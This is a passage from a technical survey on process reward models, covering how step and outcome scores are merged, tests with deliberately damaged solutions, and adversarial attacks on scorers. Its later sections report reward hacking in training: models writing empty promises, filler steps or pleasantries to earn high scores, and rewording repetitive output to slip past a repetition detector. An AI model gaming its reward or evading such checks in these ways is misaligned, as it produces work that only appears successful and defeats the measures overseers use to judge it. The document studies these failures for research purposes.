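Best-of-N picks the solution with the highest score, regardless of how many others reached the same answer. Majority voting picks the most common answer without using the scores. It can be more accurate when the PRM is weak, because an overrated solution has only one vote. For example, *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that best-of-N averaged 52.7% on competition mathematics and majority voting 57.1%, with 32 samples and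 a PRM trained on Lightman and colleagues' step labels.

An obvious compromise is to weight each vote by its PRM score. Lightman and colleagues tried this in 2023 and saw no noticeable improvement. Kuang and colleagues asked what the weights should be, and derived them as follows:

1. If no answer is favoured in advance, Bayes' theorem says that the most probable answer is the one that makes the observed solutions and scores most likely.
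2. If a given answer is right, treat every solution that reached it as correct and every other solution as wrong.
3. Assume that, once the right answer is fixed, the solutions are independent of one another, and that each score depends only on its own solution. The log-likelihood is then a sum with one term per solution.
4. Drop everything that is the same for all answers. What remains for each answer is the sum of the weights w of the solutions that reached it.

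The weight of a solution with PRM score s is

w = log [P(s | correct) / P(s | wrong)] + log [q(m − 1) / (1 − q)],

where q is the model's chance of solving the problem and m is the number of different answers. The first part measures how much more common the score is among correct solutions than among wrong ones. The second compares the model's chance of giving the right answer with its chance of giving any particular wrong one, assuming that all wrong answers are equally likely.

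A low score can make the weight negative. Suppose q = 0.5 and there are five different answers, so the second part of the weight is log 4, or 1.39. Five solutions agree on one answer, but each has a PRM score of 0.2, which is ten times as common among wrong solutions as among correct ones. Each has a weight of −2.30 + 1.39 = −0.92, so the total for their answer is −4.6. A single solution with another answer scores 0.8, which is three times as common among correct solutions as among wrong ones, so its weight is 1.10 + 1.39 = 2.48.

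The derived rule prefers the single solution. Majority voting would choose the repeated answer, and so would a vote weighted by the raw scores, since 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 is more than 0.8. Raw scores between 0 and 1 are never negative, so repeating a bad solution always helps its answer.

The main weakness is the independence assumption, because five solutions may repeat one misunderstanding and the PRM may misjudge all five in the same way. They then provide less evidence than the sum suggests. The second step also counts a right answer reached by luck as a correct solution. The rule uses process scores as evidence about the answer and does not reward sound reasoning for its own sake.

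In practice nobody knows the two score distributions for a new problem, so Kuang and colleagues fit a simple curve on problems with known answers. Their best version uses w = logit(s) − logit(b), where logit(s) = log(s / (1 − s)). Solutions that score below b count against their answer. For each of 35 pairs of a generator and a PRM, they tested many values of b and kept the most accurate. Each calibration used 1,000 problems from the larger dataset or 100 from the smaller one. The best b differed between generators because the same PRM separates right from wrong solutions better for some generators than for others.

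On average, after a one-time calibration, the calibrated vote beat the ordinary weighted vote with 37.1% of the computation on the larger dataset (roughly 12 samples instead of 32) and 21.3% on the smaller one (roughly 14 instead of 64). The next table gives average accuracy over five generators at 32 samples.

| PRM | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Raw-score vote | Calibrated vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
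| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 52.7% | 57.1% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 61.8% | 57.1% | 60.8% | 63.3% |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 58.3% | 57.1% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama3.1-DeepSeek-8B | 58.9% | 57.1% | 59.7% | 61.5% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 65.3% | 59.2% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

The calibrated vote has the best average in every row, but its lead over the next-best method ranges from 0.2 to 3.2 points. With the Skywork PRM, plain best-of-N was still slightly ahead for three of the five generators. (Majority voting ignores the PRM, so its accuracy should be the same in every row. The higher figure in the last row suggests that some of those solutions came from a different batch.)

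Calibrating the weights for each problem would improve accuracy further. When Kuang and colleagues computed the weights from each test problem's true answers, accuracy rose to between 61.7% and 68.4%. They also trained a model to predict such weights for new problems, but it generalized poorly.

### Building the outcome into the step scores

Conditional reward modeling (CRM) avoids merging altogether by training step scores that multiply to an outcome score. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, define h(t) as the probability that step t takes the solution into a state from which it can no longer reach the right answer, given that no earlier step did. The probability of a right answer after T steps is then

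S(T) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(T)).

Three steps with risks of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.10 give 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.84. Training raises S(T) for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the rest. For wrong solutions, it also raises the probability assigned to the first wrong step.

CRM uses the same arithmetic as Lightman and colleagues' product, but it learns the factors together so that the product predicts the outcome, whereas their PRM learned each factor separately. A harmless extra step can have a risk near 0, so there is much less reason for a length penalty. However, the method assumes that a solution with a right answer never entered a wrong state, so it trains the scorer to approve solutions that reach the right answer by luck. A separate process score is still needed when the soundness of the steps matters.

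Zhang and colleagues compared CRM with four other scorers in best-of-N selection, using two base models, two benchmarks and five values of N. By their published figures, CRM came first in 11 of the 20 settings, mostly at larger N. With 128 candidates for each competition problem, its better version chose a correct answer 56.6% of the time, although 90.2% of the problems had at least one correct candidate.

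Their ablation clearly shows the effect of selection pressure. When they removed the part of the training that identifies the first wrong step, accuracy fell from 47.0% with eight candidates to 38.2% with 128. With that part included, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 56.6% over the same range. Step labels made the scorer much less prone to rating wrong answers highly, even though the test counted only final answers.

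### Whether any fixed rule wins across models

No single rule for aggregating step scores works best for every scorer. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) found that the minimum beat the mean for a standard PRM, but the score at the final position worked best for PQM, a scorer that learns to rank steps against each other. Zhang and colleagues used the minimum for PQM, as did *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which followed PQM's original paper. CRM's lead over PQM may therefore be partly due to the choice of aggregation rule.

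An aggregation rule that works well for one scorer can reduce accuracy with another. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* averages its judges' step scores on the log-odds scale, a rule called mean_logit, because this worked better than taking the minimum. When the researchers applied the rule to two trained PRMs, best-of-8 accuracy fell from 45.8% to 41.7% with one and from 48.2% to 43.8% with the other. Those losses are about three to five times the gain from merging outcome and process scores in the same paper.

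Other comparisons favour other rules, often by very little. For reasoning about images, *Grounding the Score* (2026) found the geometric mean best or nearly best of five rules. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* found that the last step's score worked better than the product, but the average difference was at most one percentage point for each of the three generators. *TrajSelector* (2025) uses the arithmetic mean.

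Much of this variation makes sense given the two kinds of PRM described in the first section. If the PRM scores the correctness of each step, the product or the minimum is a natural choice. If it scores the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, the last score already reflects the earlier steps, so multiplying all the scores counts the same evidence repeatedly. Multiplying also makes little sense when a scorer's outputs have no fixed range.

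A program can also learn the aggregation rule from data. In the Japanese conference paper *アンサンブル蒸留と学習ベース集計を用いた数学的推論プロセスの検証と性能分析*, 榎本, 栗田 and 河原 (2026) used nine features of a solution's step scores, including the minimum, mean, spread, last score and number of steps, to train decision trees to predict whether the solution is correct. The last score was by far the most important feature.

Across four PRMs and three benchmarks, the learned rule beat the best of four fixed rules in only five of 12 cases. Its best result was on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where it raised one PRM's accuracy from 16.00% to 20.67%. The exam has 30 problems and the researchers ran the test five times, so the improvement was seven more right answers in 150 attempts. For an outcome-trained scorer on the same exam, the learned rule cut accuracy from 20.00% to 12.67%. On the other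 two benchmarks, majority voting beat every scorer under every rule.

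## Tests with deliberately damaged reasoning

When researchers damage a solution on purpose, they know what is wrong with it and which way its score should move. Best-of-N tests lack this control, because the candidates contain whatever errors the model made and the tests are usually scored only on right answers.

### Geometric and arithmetic merging on edited rationales

The most direct comparison of two merging rules on damaged text comes from Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*. They work with generative reward models, which are language models that compare two responses, write a rationale and then give a verdict on which response is better. Their method, Decision-Certificate Supervision, scores each rationale from 0 to 1 on three qualities:

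- Soundness is whether the claims are true of the two responses and follow from one another. An unsupported claim also lowers the score of every conclusion that rests on it.
- Coverage is the share of the important issues that the rationale deals with. A separate model lists up to six issues without seeing the rationale.
- Decision support is whether the verified findings are enough to justify the verdict. Any criterion that the rationale leaves open counts against the verdict.

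For code and science questions, decision support is scored on correctness (weight 0.40), instruction following (0.25), completeness (0.20) and clarity (0.15). Suppose a rationale shows that response A is better on correctness and instruction following, leaves the other two criteria unsettled, and ends in a choice of A. The margin for A is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, so the score is (1 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.65. If the same rationale ended in a choice of B, the score would be 0.

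All three parts are aspects of a rationale and none is an outcome score, so the comparison does not test how to merge outcome and process scores. Sun, Bai and colleagues merge those two elsewhere in their method, using a weighted arithmetic mean that gives the outcome two thirds of the weight, but they tested no other rule there.

They describe making five kinds of edit to 2,000 judgments. Three are harmful: inventing evidence, deleting the parts that support the verdict, and reversing the verdict while leaving the rationale unchanged. The other two are meant to be harmless: adding a true advantage of the losing response, and adding true but irrelevant details. A harmful edit counts as caught if the score falls by more than 0.05, and a harmless edit counts as tolerated if the score doesn't fall by more than that.

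| Edit | Soundness alone | Coverage alone | Decision support alone | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence, caught | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% | 86.5% |
| Missing key issues, caught | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% | 62.5% |
| Reversed verdict, caught | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| True advantage of the loser, tolerated | – | – | – | 83.5% | 86.0% |
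| Irrelevant true details, tolerated | – | – | – | 79.5% | 81.5% |

Using all three parts matters far more than how they are merged. Each part alone misses most cases of at least one of the three harmful edits, while either mean catches well over half the cases of each edit.

The geometric mean catches more harmful edits than the arithmetic mean but also raises more false alarms. It averages 83.0% on the harmful edits and 81.5% on the harmless ones, against 79.7% and 83.8% for the arithmetic mean. When the two groups are weighted equally, the two methods are almost tied, at 82.2% for the geometric mean and 81.7% for the arithmetic mean.

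Part of the difference comes from the fixed threshold. If one part falls from 0.5 to 0.4 while the others stay at 1, the geometric mean drops by 0.057 and the arithmetic mean by 0.033, so only the geometric mean's drop exceeds the threshold. With a lower threshold, the arithmetic mean might catch as many harmful edits as the geometric mean, with as many false alarms.

The sample also looks smaller than 2,000 per edit. Every rate in the table except those for missing issues is a multiple of 0.5%, as it would be with 200 judgments per edit. If so, the geometric mean's lead on invented evidence amounts to six judgments.

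The rules differed much more when Sun, Bai and colleagues used them to choose training examples for a judge with 8 billion parameters. The researchers measured position-consistent accuracy, which counts a comparison as correct only if the judge picks the right response regardless of which of the two is shown first.

| How they chose the training examples | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the verdict only | 46.7% | 39.1% |
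| Also rationale quality, arithmetic mean | 43.0% | 40.6% |
| Also rationale quality, geometric mean | 52.9% | 42.6% |

The 9.9-point lead on RM-Bench is surprisingly large, given how similarly the two rules respond to edits. The arithmetic version even did worse there than a method that ignores rationale quality.

Another fixed threshold may be partly responsible. When all the sampled judgments reach the right verdict, the method trains on a pair only if their rationale scores differ by more than 0.25. If one part scores 1 in the better rationale and 0.4 in the worse, and the other parts score 1 in both, the gap is 0.26 under the geometric mean and 0.20 under the arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean would therefore supply fewer training pairs at the same threshold. Chance could also contribute, since the comparison gives only one figure per rule and no spread over repeated runs.

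### Flawed reasoning behind a right answer

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built 1,001 solutions in which flawed reasoning leads to a right answer. They kept the final answer and either removed a fact from the problem, removed a necessary step, shuffled the steps, or had a model replace the argument with a circular one.

Nine reasoning models marked each solution from 0 to 3, and any mark below 3 counted as catching the flaw. When the flawed solution still reached the right answer, Claude Fable 5 did best, catching 83.4% of the flaws, while GPT 5 caught 51.6%. When the answer was also wrong, every model caught at least 97.4%. People caught 74.5% of the flaws behind right answers, though on a smaller and easier set of problems.

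Models trained specifically to judge reasoning had the same weakness. Three PRMs and one model that judges whole solutions caught 69.5% to 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers, but only 41.6% to 67.8% of those with right answers. For missing steps, the range was 18% to 49%.

Two of the PRMs rejected a solution if its lowest step score was below 0.5, but many flawed solutions still passed. When a step is missing, the remaining steps may all be true, so using the lowest score helps only if the PRM gives a low score to the step after the gap. *C2-Faith* (2026) reports a related pattern for a language model judge, whose successes more often involved concrete mathematics, such as fractions and roots, than procedural wording.

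Some of these misses are debatable. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The damaged solution says 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives 25 miles as the distance between stops without showing the subtraction. DeepSeek-R1 gave it full marks, reasoning that the student must have subtracted the 15. Many teachers would do the same, although the experiment's marking instructions required a lower mark.

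A further test shows that a correct final answer itself sways the judges. Sun, Yeo and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer, changing nothing else. This reversed between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts, depending on the model. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found a similar effect in small models that read a worked solution before answering, but it almost disappeared in a model with 32 billion parameters.

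A process score from such a judge is partly an outcome score, so merging it with a separate outcome score counts the answer twice.

### Three levels of pressure on process reward models

Tests with damaged solutions show what a scorer misses when nobody is trying to fool it. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested PRMs first with edited solutions, then with a computer search for text that raises the score, and finally by training a model with the PRM score as its only reward.

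The tests used two kinds of PRM. The Skywork PRMs estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, so the last step's score serves as the process score. The Qwen PRM is designed to find the first error, so its process score is the lowest score of any step. The table gives the average change in score after each edit for the 7-billion-parameter versions.

| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
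|---|---|---|
| Rewording the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Making it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Making it more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Changing the numbers in the problem but not in the solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Inserting a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Removing the problem altogether | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs correctly give similar scores when a solution is reworded, but they respond unevenly to damaged logic. A false assumption barely changes the Skywork PRM's scores. That may be reasonable for a score that estimates eventual success, because the later steps in the published example do not seem to need the assumption. The Qwen PRM's scores fall sharply on average, but it still gives high scores to many of the damaged solutions.

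The published figures conflict on whether the Skywork or Qwen PRM is better at detecting that a solution belongs to a different problem. When a solution is paired with an unrelated problem, the charts show the Skywork score usually falling by about 0.8 and the Qwen score hardly changing. But the table of averages gives changes of −0.20 for Skywork and −0.32 for Qwen.

For the second level, Tiwari and colleagues searched for added text that would raise the scores of invalid solutions, then tried it on invalid solutions not used in the search. The search needs access to the PRM's internals, so this test measures a worst case.

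| PRM | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.287 | 0.245 |

Tiwari and colleagues suggest that using the minimum step score protected the Qwen PRM, because raising one step's score does not help if another step stays low. The evidence is weak. The larger Skywork PRM also mostly resisted, even though it uses the last step's score. On the solutions used for the search, the Qwen score fell from 0.658 to 0.437, so the search may have failed to find the PRM's weak points. Each average also covers only eight solutions.

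The third level required no access to the PRM's internals. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2024 AIME problems, with the PRM score as the only reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one problem in 30.

With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The model had learned to write a single sentence promising to solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no error, so its minimum step score is high. Even if taking the minimum protects against added text, it did not stop the model from earning a high reward without attempting a solution.

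Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork-trained model had learned by rewording its solutions to problems from the 2025 exam without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the model before training, so 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but this does not show that the model reasoned better, because its accuracy on the training problems had hardly changed.

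At the first level, rewording ordinary solutions changed the larger Skywork PRM's score by only 0.02 on average. Rewording the trained model's solutions lowered the smaller PRM's score by 0.17. The two PRMs differ in size, but a scorer can probably seem insensitive to style until a model starts optimising for its score.

The problems were very hard for such a small model, so its accuracy was unlikely to rise much. The experiment shows that a PRM's score can rise sharply without any gain in accuracy, but not how often this would happen on problems the model can sometimes solve.

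### Why accepting a wrong step costs more than rejecting a right one

A scorer makes a false positive when it accepts something wrong and a false negative when it rejects something right. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, argue that false positives do more harm in best-of-N selection.

Their argument uses a scorer that only accepts or rejects. Let r be the share of sampled solutions that are right, a the share of wrong solutions that the scorer accepts, and b the share of right solutions that it rejects. The accepted solutions then consist of r(1 − b) right ones and (1 − r)a wrong ones. With many samples, at least one solution is almost certain to pass, and the selection is in effect a random draw from those that do. Accuracy therefore approaches

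r(1 − b) / [r(1 − b) + (1 − r)a].

If a is above 0, this limit is below 1 no matter how many solutions the system samples. If a is 0, the limit is 1 for any b below 1. The next table shows this limit for a model that is right 30% of the time.

| Samples | Scorer accepts 20% of wrong solutions, rejects no right ones | Scorer rejects 20% of right solutions, accepts no wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
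| 4 | 61% | 69% |
| 16 | 68% | 99% |
| No limit | 68% | 100% |

The contrast is this clear only when the scorer makes one kind of error. If it accepts some wrong solutions, rejecting right ones also lowers the ceiling. For example, if the scorer in the middle column also rejected half of the right solutions, its ceiling would fall from 68% to 52%. For a given r, the ceiling depends on (1 − b) / a, the rate at which the scorer accepts right solutions divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones.

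PRMs accept many wrong steps. On *PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark of labelled steps, the Qwen PRM accepts 95% of correct steps but also 69% of wrong ones. Agrawal and colleagues partly blame the training data. In the step-labelled data that Lightman and colleagues released, only 14.2% of whole solutions are correct but 73.1% of steps are, so a PRM can match most of the labels by approving nearly every step.

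Style may also contribute to overrating. In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) show a PRM giving 0.973 to a step that requires x to be both at least 5 and at most −5. They argue that PRMs learn to reward features such as step length and stock phrases, which tend to accompany high labels. Correcting for these features during a step-by-step search raised average accuracy by 2.9 points on competition problems and 1.6 on grade-school problems. The correction lowered the scores of overrated steps by only about 0.04 on average, so it changes choices between steps with similar scores but leaves most of the overrating in place.

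Agrawal and colleagues retrained the Qwen PRM to rank a correct next step above an incorrect one. Some of the incorrect examples were later steps from the same solution, placed too early. The false-positive rate fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the false-negative rate rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. The ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate, (1 − b) / a, improved from 1.38 to 1.85.

The extra false negatives add up when the process score is the lowest step score. If errors on different steps are independent, the original PRM would accept about 65% of sound ten-step solutions and the retrained one about 26%. Selection with the retrained PRM would need more samples, but the solutions it accepted would be more trustworthy.

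Agrawal and colleagues also trained a small model with each PRM as the reward. The retrained PRM gave higher accuracy on three of six benchmarks, including a rise from 31.2% to 42.5% on grade-school problems. It gave slightly lower accuracy on two others, and accuracy on the sixth was zero with both PRMs.

### What a gameable process score would do to each merging rule

The PRM tests attacked only the process score, so any conclusion about combined scores is an inference, and it depends heavily on whether the outcome score comes from a reliable verifier.

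When an answer is wrong, its outcome score is 0, and the PRM's score affects the combined score only under the arithmetic mean. With equal weights, the added text that raised the small Skywork PRM's score from 0.305 to 0.924 would raise the combined score from 0.15 to 0.46. The empty sentence that the Qwen PRM scored at 1.0 would get a combined score of 0.5. With an outcome weight of 0.3, it would get 0.7, more than the 0.65 for a right answer whose steps score 0.5.

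On very hard problems, even a large outcome weight would probably not have stopped the gaming that Tiwari and colleagues saw. If each sampled solution has a 3% chance of being right, 78% of groups of eight contain only wrong answers. In those groups, only the process score distinguishes one solution from another under the arithmetic mean, whatever the outcome weight, while the stricter rules give no signal.

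When the answer is right, the product, the minimum and the gate all return the process score, so they repeat all of its errors. In the tests by Sun, Yeo and colleagues, the Qwen PRM accepted 79.3% of sound solutions with right answers and 32.2% of flawed ones. If 20% of a model's right answers had flawed reasoning, keeping only those that the PRM accepts would cut the flawed share to about 9%, but would also discard a fifth of the sound solutions. Training could make the flawed share worse, because the strictest rules give the most reward for disguising bad steps behind a right answer, as the faking calculation in the section on mathematics shows.

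False negatives are also more damaging in training than in best-of-N selection, because GRPO actively discourages low-scoring solutions. Take a group with two sound, right solutions and two wrong ones. The PRM scores one sound solution at 0.9, misjudges the other at 0.1, and gives each wrong solution 0.3. The misjudged solution's advantage depends on the merging rule:

| Merging rule | Advantage of the misjudged solution |
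|---|---|
| Equal-weight arithmetic mean | +0.30 |
| Equal-weight geometric mean | 0 |
| Product, minimum or gate on the outcome | −0.40 |

If the PRM wrongly rejects sound reasoning that leads to a right answer, training with the product, the minimum or the gate would push the model away from that solution. The arithmetic mean would still reinforce it, because the outcome score makes up for the PRM's mistake. A PRM that rejects more right steps in order to accept fewer wrong ones therefore suits best-of-N selection better than training with a strict merging rule.

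## Training experiments in which models gamed the score

Training puts the strongest optimisation pressure on a score, because the model itself changes to raise it. If a scoring flaw affects one sampled solution in a thousand, exploiting it can become the model's usual behaviour within a few hundred updates. When Tiwari and colleagues used a PRM's score as the only reward, their model learned to write one empty sentence. Adding an outcome score to the reward often fails to prevent this kind of gaming.

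### Needless steps that raise a sum

The obvious way to use both scores in training is to add them. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tried this on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards. They trained it on mathematics problems with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. With K steps scored s₁ to s_K by a PRM, the reward for a solution was

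R = 5 · (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K,

minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. They also tried replacing the step scores with a learned outcome score, which estimates whether the answer is right. The table gives accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, first when the model always picks its most likely next word and then when it samples.

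| Reward | Most likely word | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Right answers only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Plus learned outcome score | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Plus sum of step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.16% | 14.68% |

Adding the learned outcome score made no difference, presumably because the reward already included the exact outcome. Adding the step scores made the model less accurate after the first of five planned passes through the data. Accuracy fell by more than half from its level before any training when the model always chose the most likely next word, and by about two points when it sampled its words.

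The model had learned to write more steps. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with "Understand pattern", which the PRM scored at 0.98, and "Find known numbers", at 0.97. Much later it wrote steps such as "Step nothing", at 0.13, and an emoji, at 0.20. The total reward was 146.42. No step can score more than 1, so the solution must have had over 140 steps.

Most of these scores are correct by the PRM's own standard. Gao and colleagues labelled its training data by having another model continue each partial solution eight times, and they counted a step as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. A solution can still reach the right answer after "Understand pattern", so a high score for that step is appropriate, and the problem comes from adding the scores up.

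Suppose a solution has four useful steps, each scored 0.9. It earns 8.6 if its answer is right (5 for the answer plus 3.6 for the steps) and 3.6 if its answer is wrong. Adding six needless but correct steps at 0.95 each would raise the wrong solution's score by 5.7, and adding 34 nonsense steps at 0.15 each would raise it by 5.1. Either kind of filler puts it above the right solution's 8.6. A larger weight on the outcome only raises the number of filler steps needed.

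Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. One of them, clipping, replaces each step score s with the smaller of s − η and 0, where η is a threshold. A step that scores above the threshold adds nothing to the reward and a step that scores below it lowers the reward, so the process part of the reward can never exceed 0, no matter how many steps there are.

Delta gives each step except the last two its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step gets 0 because the outcome already rewards it. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.95. Their Delta rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0, which add up to 0.9, the score of the first step. The later scores always cancel, so the total cannot grow with length.

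The next table applies the formulas to the example above, with η = 0.5.

| Solution | Plain sum | Clipping | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, 4 useful steps | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Right answer, plus 6 needless steps at 0.95 | 14.3 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Wrong answer, plus 6 needless steps at 0.95 | 9.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wrong answer, plus 34 nonsense steps at 0.15 | 8.7 | −11.9 | 0.9 |

Steps after the first still count under Delta, because PPO credits each step with the total reward from that point on. For the four steps above, those totals are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0, plus the outcome. Each step except the last is therefore credited with its own score, and no earlier step gains when the model adds filler later. A needless step with an unusually high score can still get a little extra credit itself. With clipping, an additional step can only lose points, which gives the model an incentive to write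 fewer steps.

More familiar fixes for length did not work as well. Gao and colleagues took a correct solution and padded it with nonsense steps, copies of a middle step or copies of the last sentence. When they subtracted a constant for each step, all three padded versions still had a higher reward than the original. Dividing the total reward by the number of steps failed when they repeated the last sentence often enough. For example, if the steps score 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.98, their average is 0.845, but ten more copies of the last step raise it to 0.94.

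With both remedies, accuracy rose to 31.44%, compared with 30.58% when training rewarded only right answers, a difference of 43 problems out of 5,000. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding the repaired step scores changed accuracy by −0.42 to +0.86 points when the models always output the most likely next word, and by +0.4 to +1.8 points when they sampled. The remedies clearly stopped the damage, but the PRM added little beyond that, at least for these models.

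### Crediting the worst step instead of the sum

In *Stop Summation* (NeurIPS 2025), Cheng, Qiao and colleagues blamed the same sum but replaced it with a minimum, in a method called PURE. They took the idea from best-of-N selection, where researchers often judge a solution by its lowest step score, and argued that training should aim to raise that score too.

Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with its own score plus all the scores after it. PURE gives the lowest score to every step up to and including the worst one, and 0 to every later step. The reasoning is that the early steps led the model to the worst step, while the later ones cannot change the lowest score.

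A response might contain two steps of thinking aloud, a wrong step and a conclusion. Cheng and colleagues' PRM can give a negative score to a wrong step like this one.

| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 2. Describes a plan | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| 3. Makes an algebra mistake | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| 4. Draws a conclusion | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

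If we ignore the comparison with other responses, the sum encourages the model to restate and plan but discourages the step where it tries to solve the problem, while the minimum discourages every step that led to the mistake. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in a real nine-step response about rotating a complex number. Under the sum, its three opening thinking steps got credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, although the solution went wrong at the fifth step. Under a softened minimum, every step got negative credit, and the fifth got the lowest.

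Implementing PURE requires changing only the step scores. It multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/T), with the weights adding up to 1, and then sums the results as usual. When T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. Cheng and colleagues used T = 0.1, which gives the wrong step in the example over 99.9% of the weight.

The minimum removes the reward for filler but creates one for stopping early. The table below lists the total process rewards for four responses, starting with the one above.

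| Response | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, then a mistake | 0.9, 0.8, −0.6, 0.3 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| The same with two more thinking steps | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, −0.6, 0.3 | 3.2 | −0.6 |
| Complete correct solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Thinking only | 0.9, 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

When a response is scored by its lowest step score, another step can lower the score but never raise it. A model therefore gains nothing by adding thinking steps, but a response that never attempts the problem gets 0.8, more than the 0.7 for a complete correct solution. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) credits PURE with preventing models from always writing "thinking" steps without solving the problem. On this arithmetic, that gives PURE too much credit. Taking the minimum stops a model from padding its response with such steps,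 but something else in the reward has to make it solve the problem.

#### Three kinds of gaming

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 competition problems. When they summed step scores to assign credit, training on the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at update 25, whether they used the PRM alone or added some verified answers. By update 80, the model's average over five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. When they used the minimum step score instead, the PRM-only run lasted until update 270, when its process reward rose sharply while the share of correct answers fell.

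They found three kinds of gaming, each with a different cause.

The first was thinking without solving, which they attribute to the sum. One model, given a trigonometric expression to evaluate, wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to use. In the last step it instructed the reader to combine the results, but it had not calculated any.

The second way the model gamed the score was to write the whole solution as one step. The PRM splits a response wherever it finds a blank line, so the model stopped leaving blank lines. This raised the score because an early version of the method took the average reward per step of other responses to the same problem and subtracted it once for every step. Suppose that average is 0.1, and two responses each have a total process reward of 0.5. A five-step response scores 0.5 − 5 × 0.1 = 0, while a one-step response scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Cheng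 and colleagues fixed this with a baseline that does not depend on the number of steps.

The third kind was an empty or irrelevant reply, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." This was the most common result of training on the PRM alone. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score cannot reflect that the pleasantry is the entire response. The reply contains no mistake and its minimum score is high, which no change to the baseline will fix.

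#### What verified answers added

Cheng and colleagues trained models with three different rewards and compared their average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. The rewards were the verifier on every problem, the PRM on every problem, and the PRM plus the verifier on a random tenth of the problems.

| Model | Before training | Verifier only | PRM only | PRM plus 10% verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
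| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

(The paper gives 49.3% for the mathematics-trained 7B model with the PRM only, but its five benchmark scores average 48.3%.)

PRM-only training therefore did about as well as verifier-only training, and it reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 with about 30% as many updates. However, these figures come from the best saved version of each model, which for the PRM-only runs was saved before the collapse. Someone without correct answers to test against would find it hard to know when to stop training.

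Adding the verified answers gave the best result for all three models. However, most of the lead behind the headline figure of 53.3% comes from one 40-problem competition, where the combined reward scored 82.5% and the other two rewards each scored 60%, a difference of nine problems. On the other four benchmarks, the combined reward leads the verifier alone by an average of only 0.6 points. The gains for the other two models are spread more evenly over the benchmarks, so they are better evidence for mixing the rewards.

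Gaming also occurred when a verifier checked the answers. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process reward for Qwen2.5-7B, the mixed run collapsed at update 365. Four updates earlier, the model had begun to produce long, highly repetitive responses that still contained the right answer, so the verifier gave them full marks. The researchers used a repetition detector to reject these responses, but the model then learned to repeat itself in different words, which the detector missed.

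### A video-editing agent that stopped finishing its work

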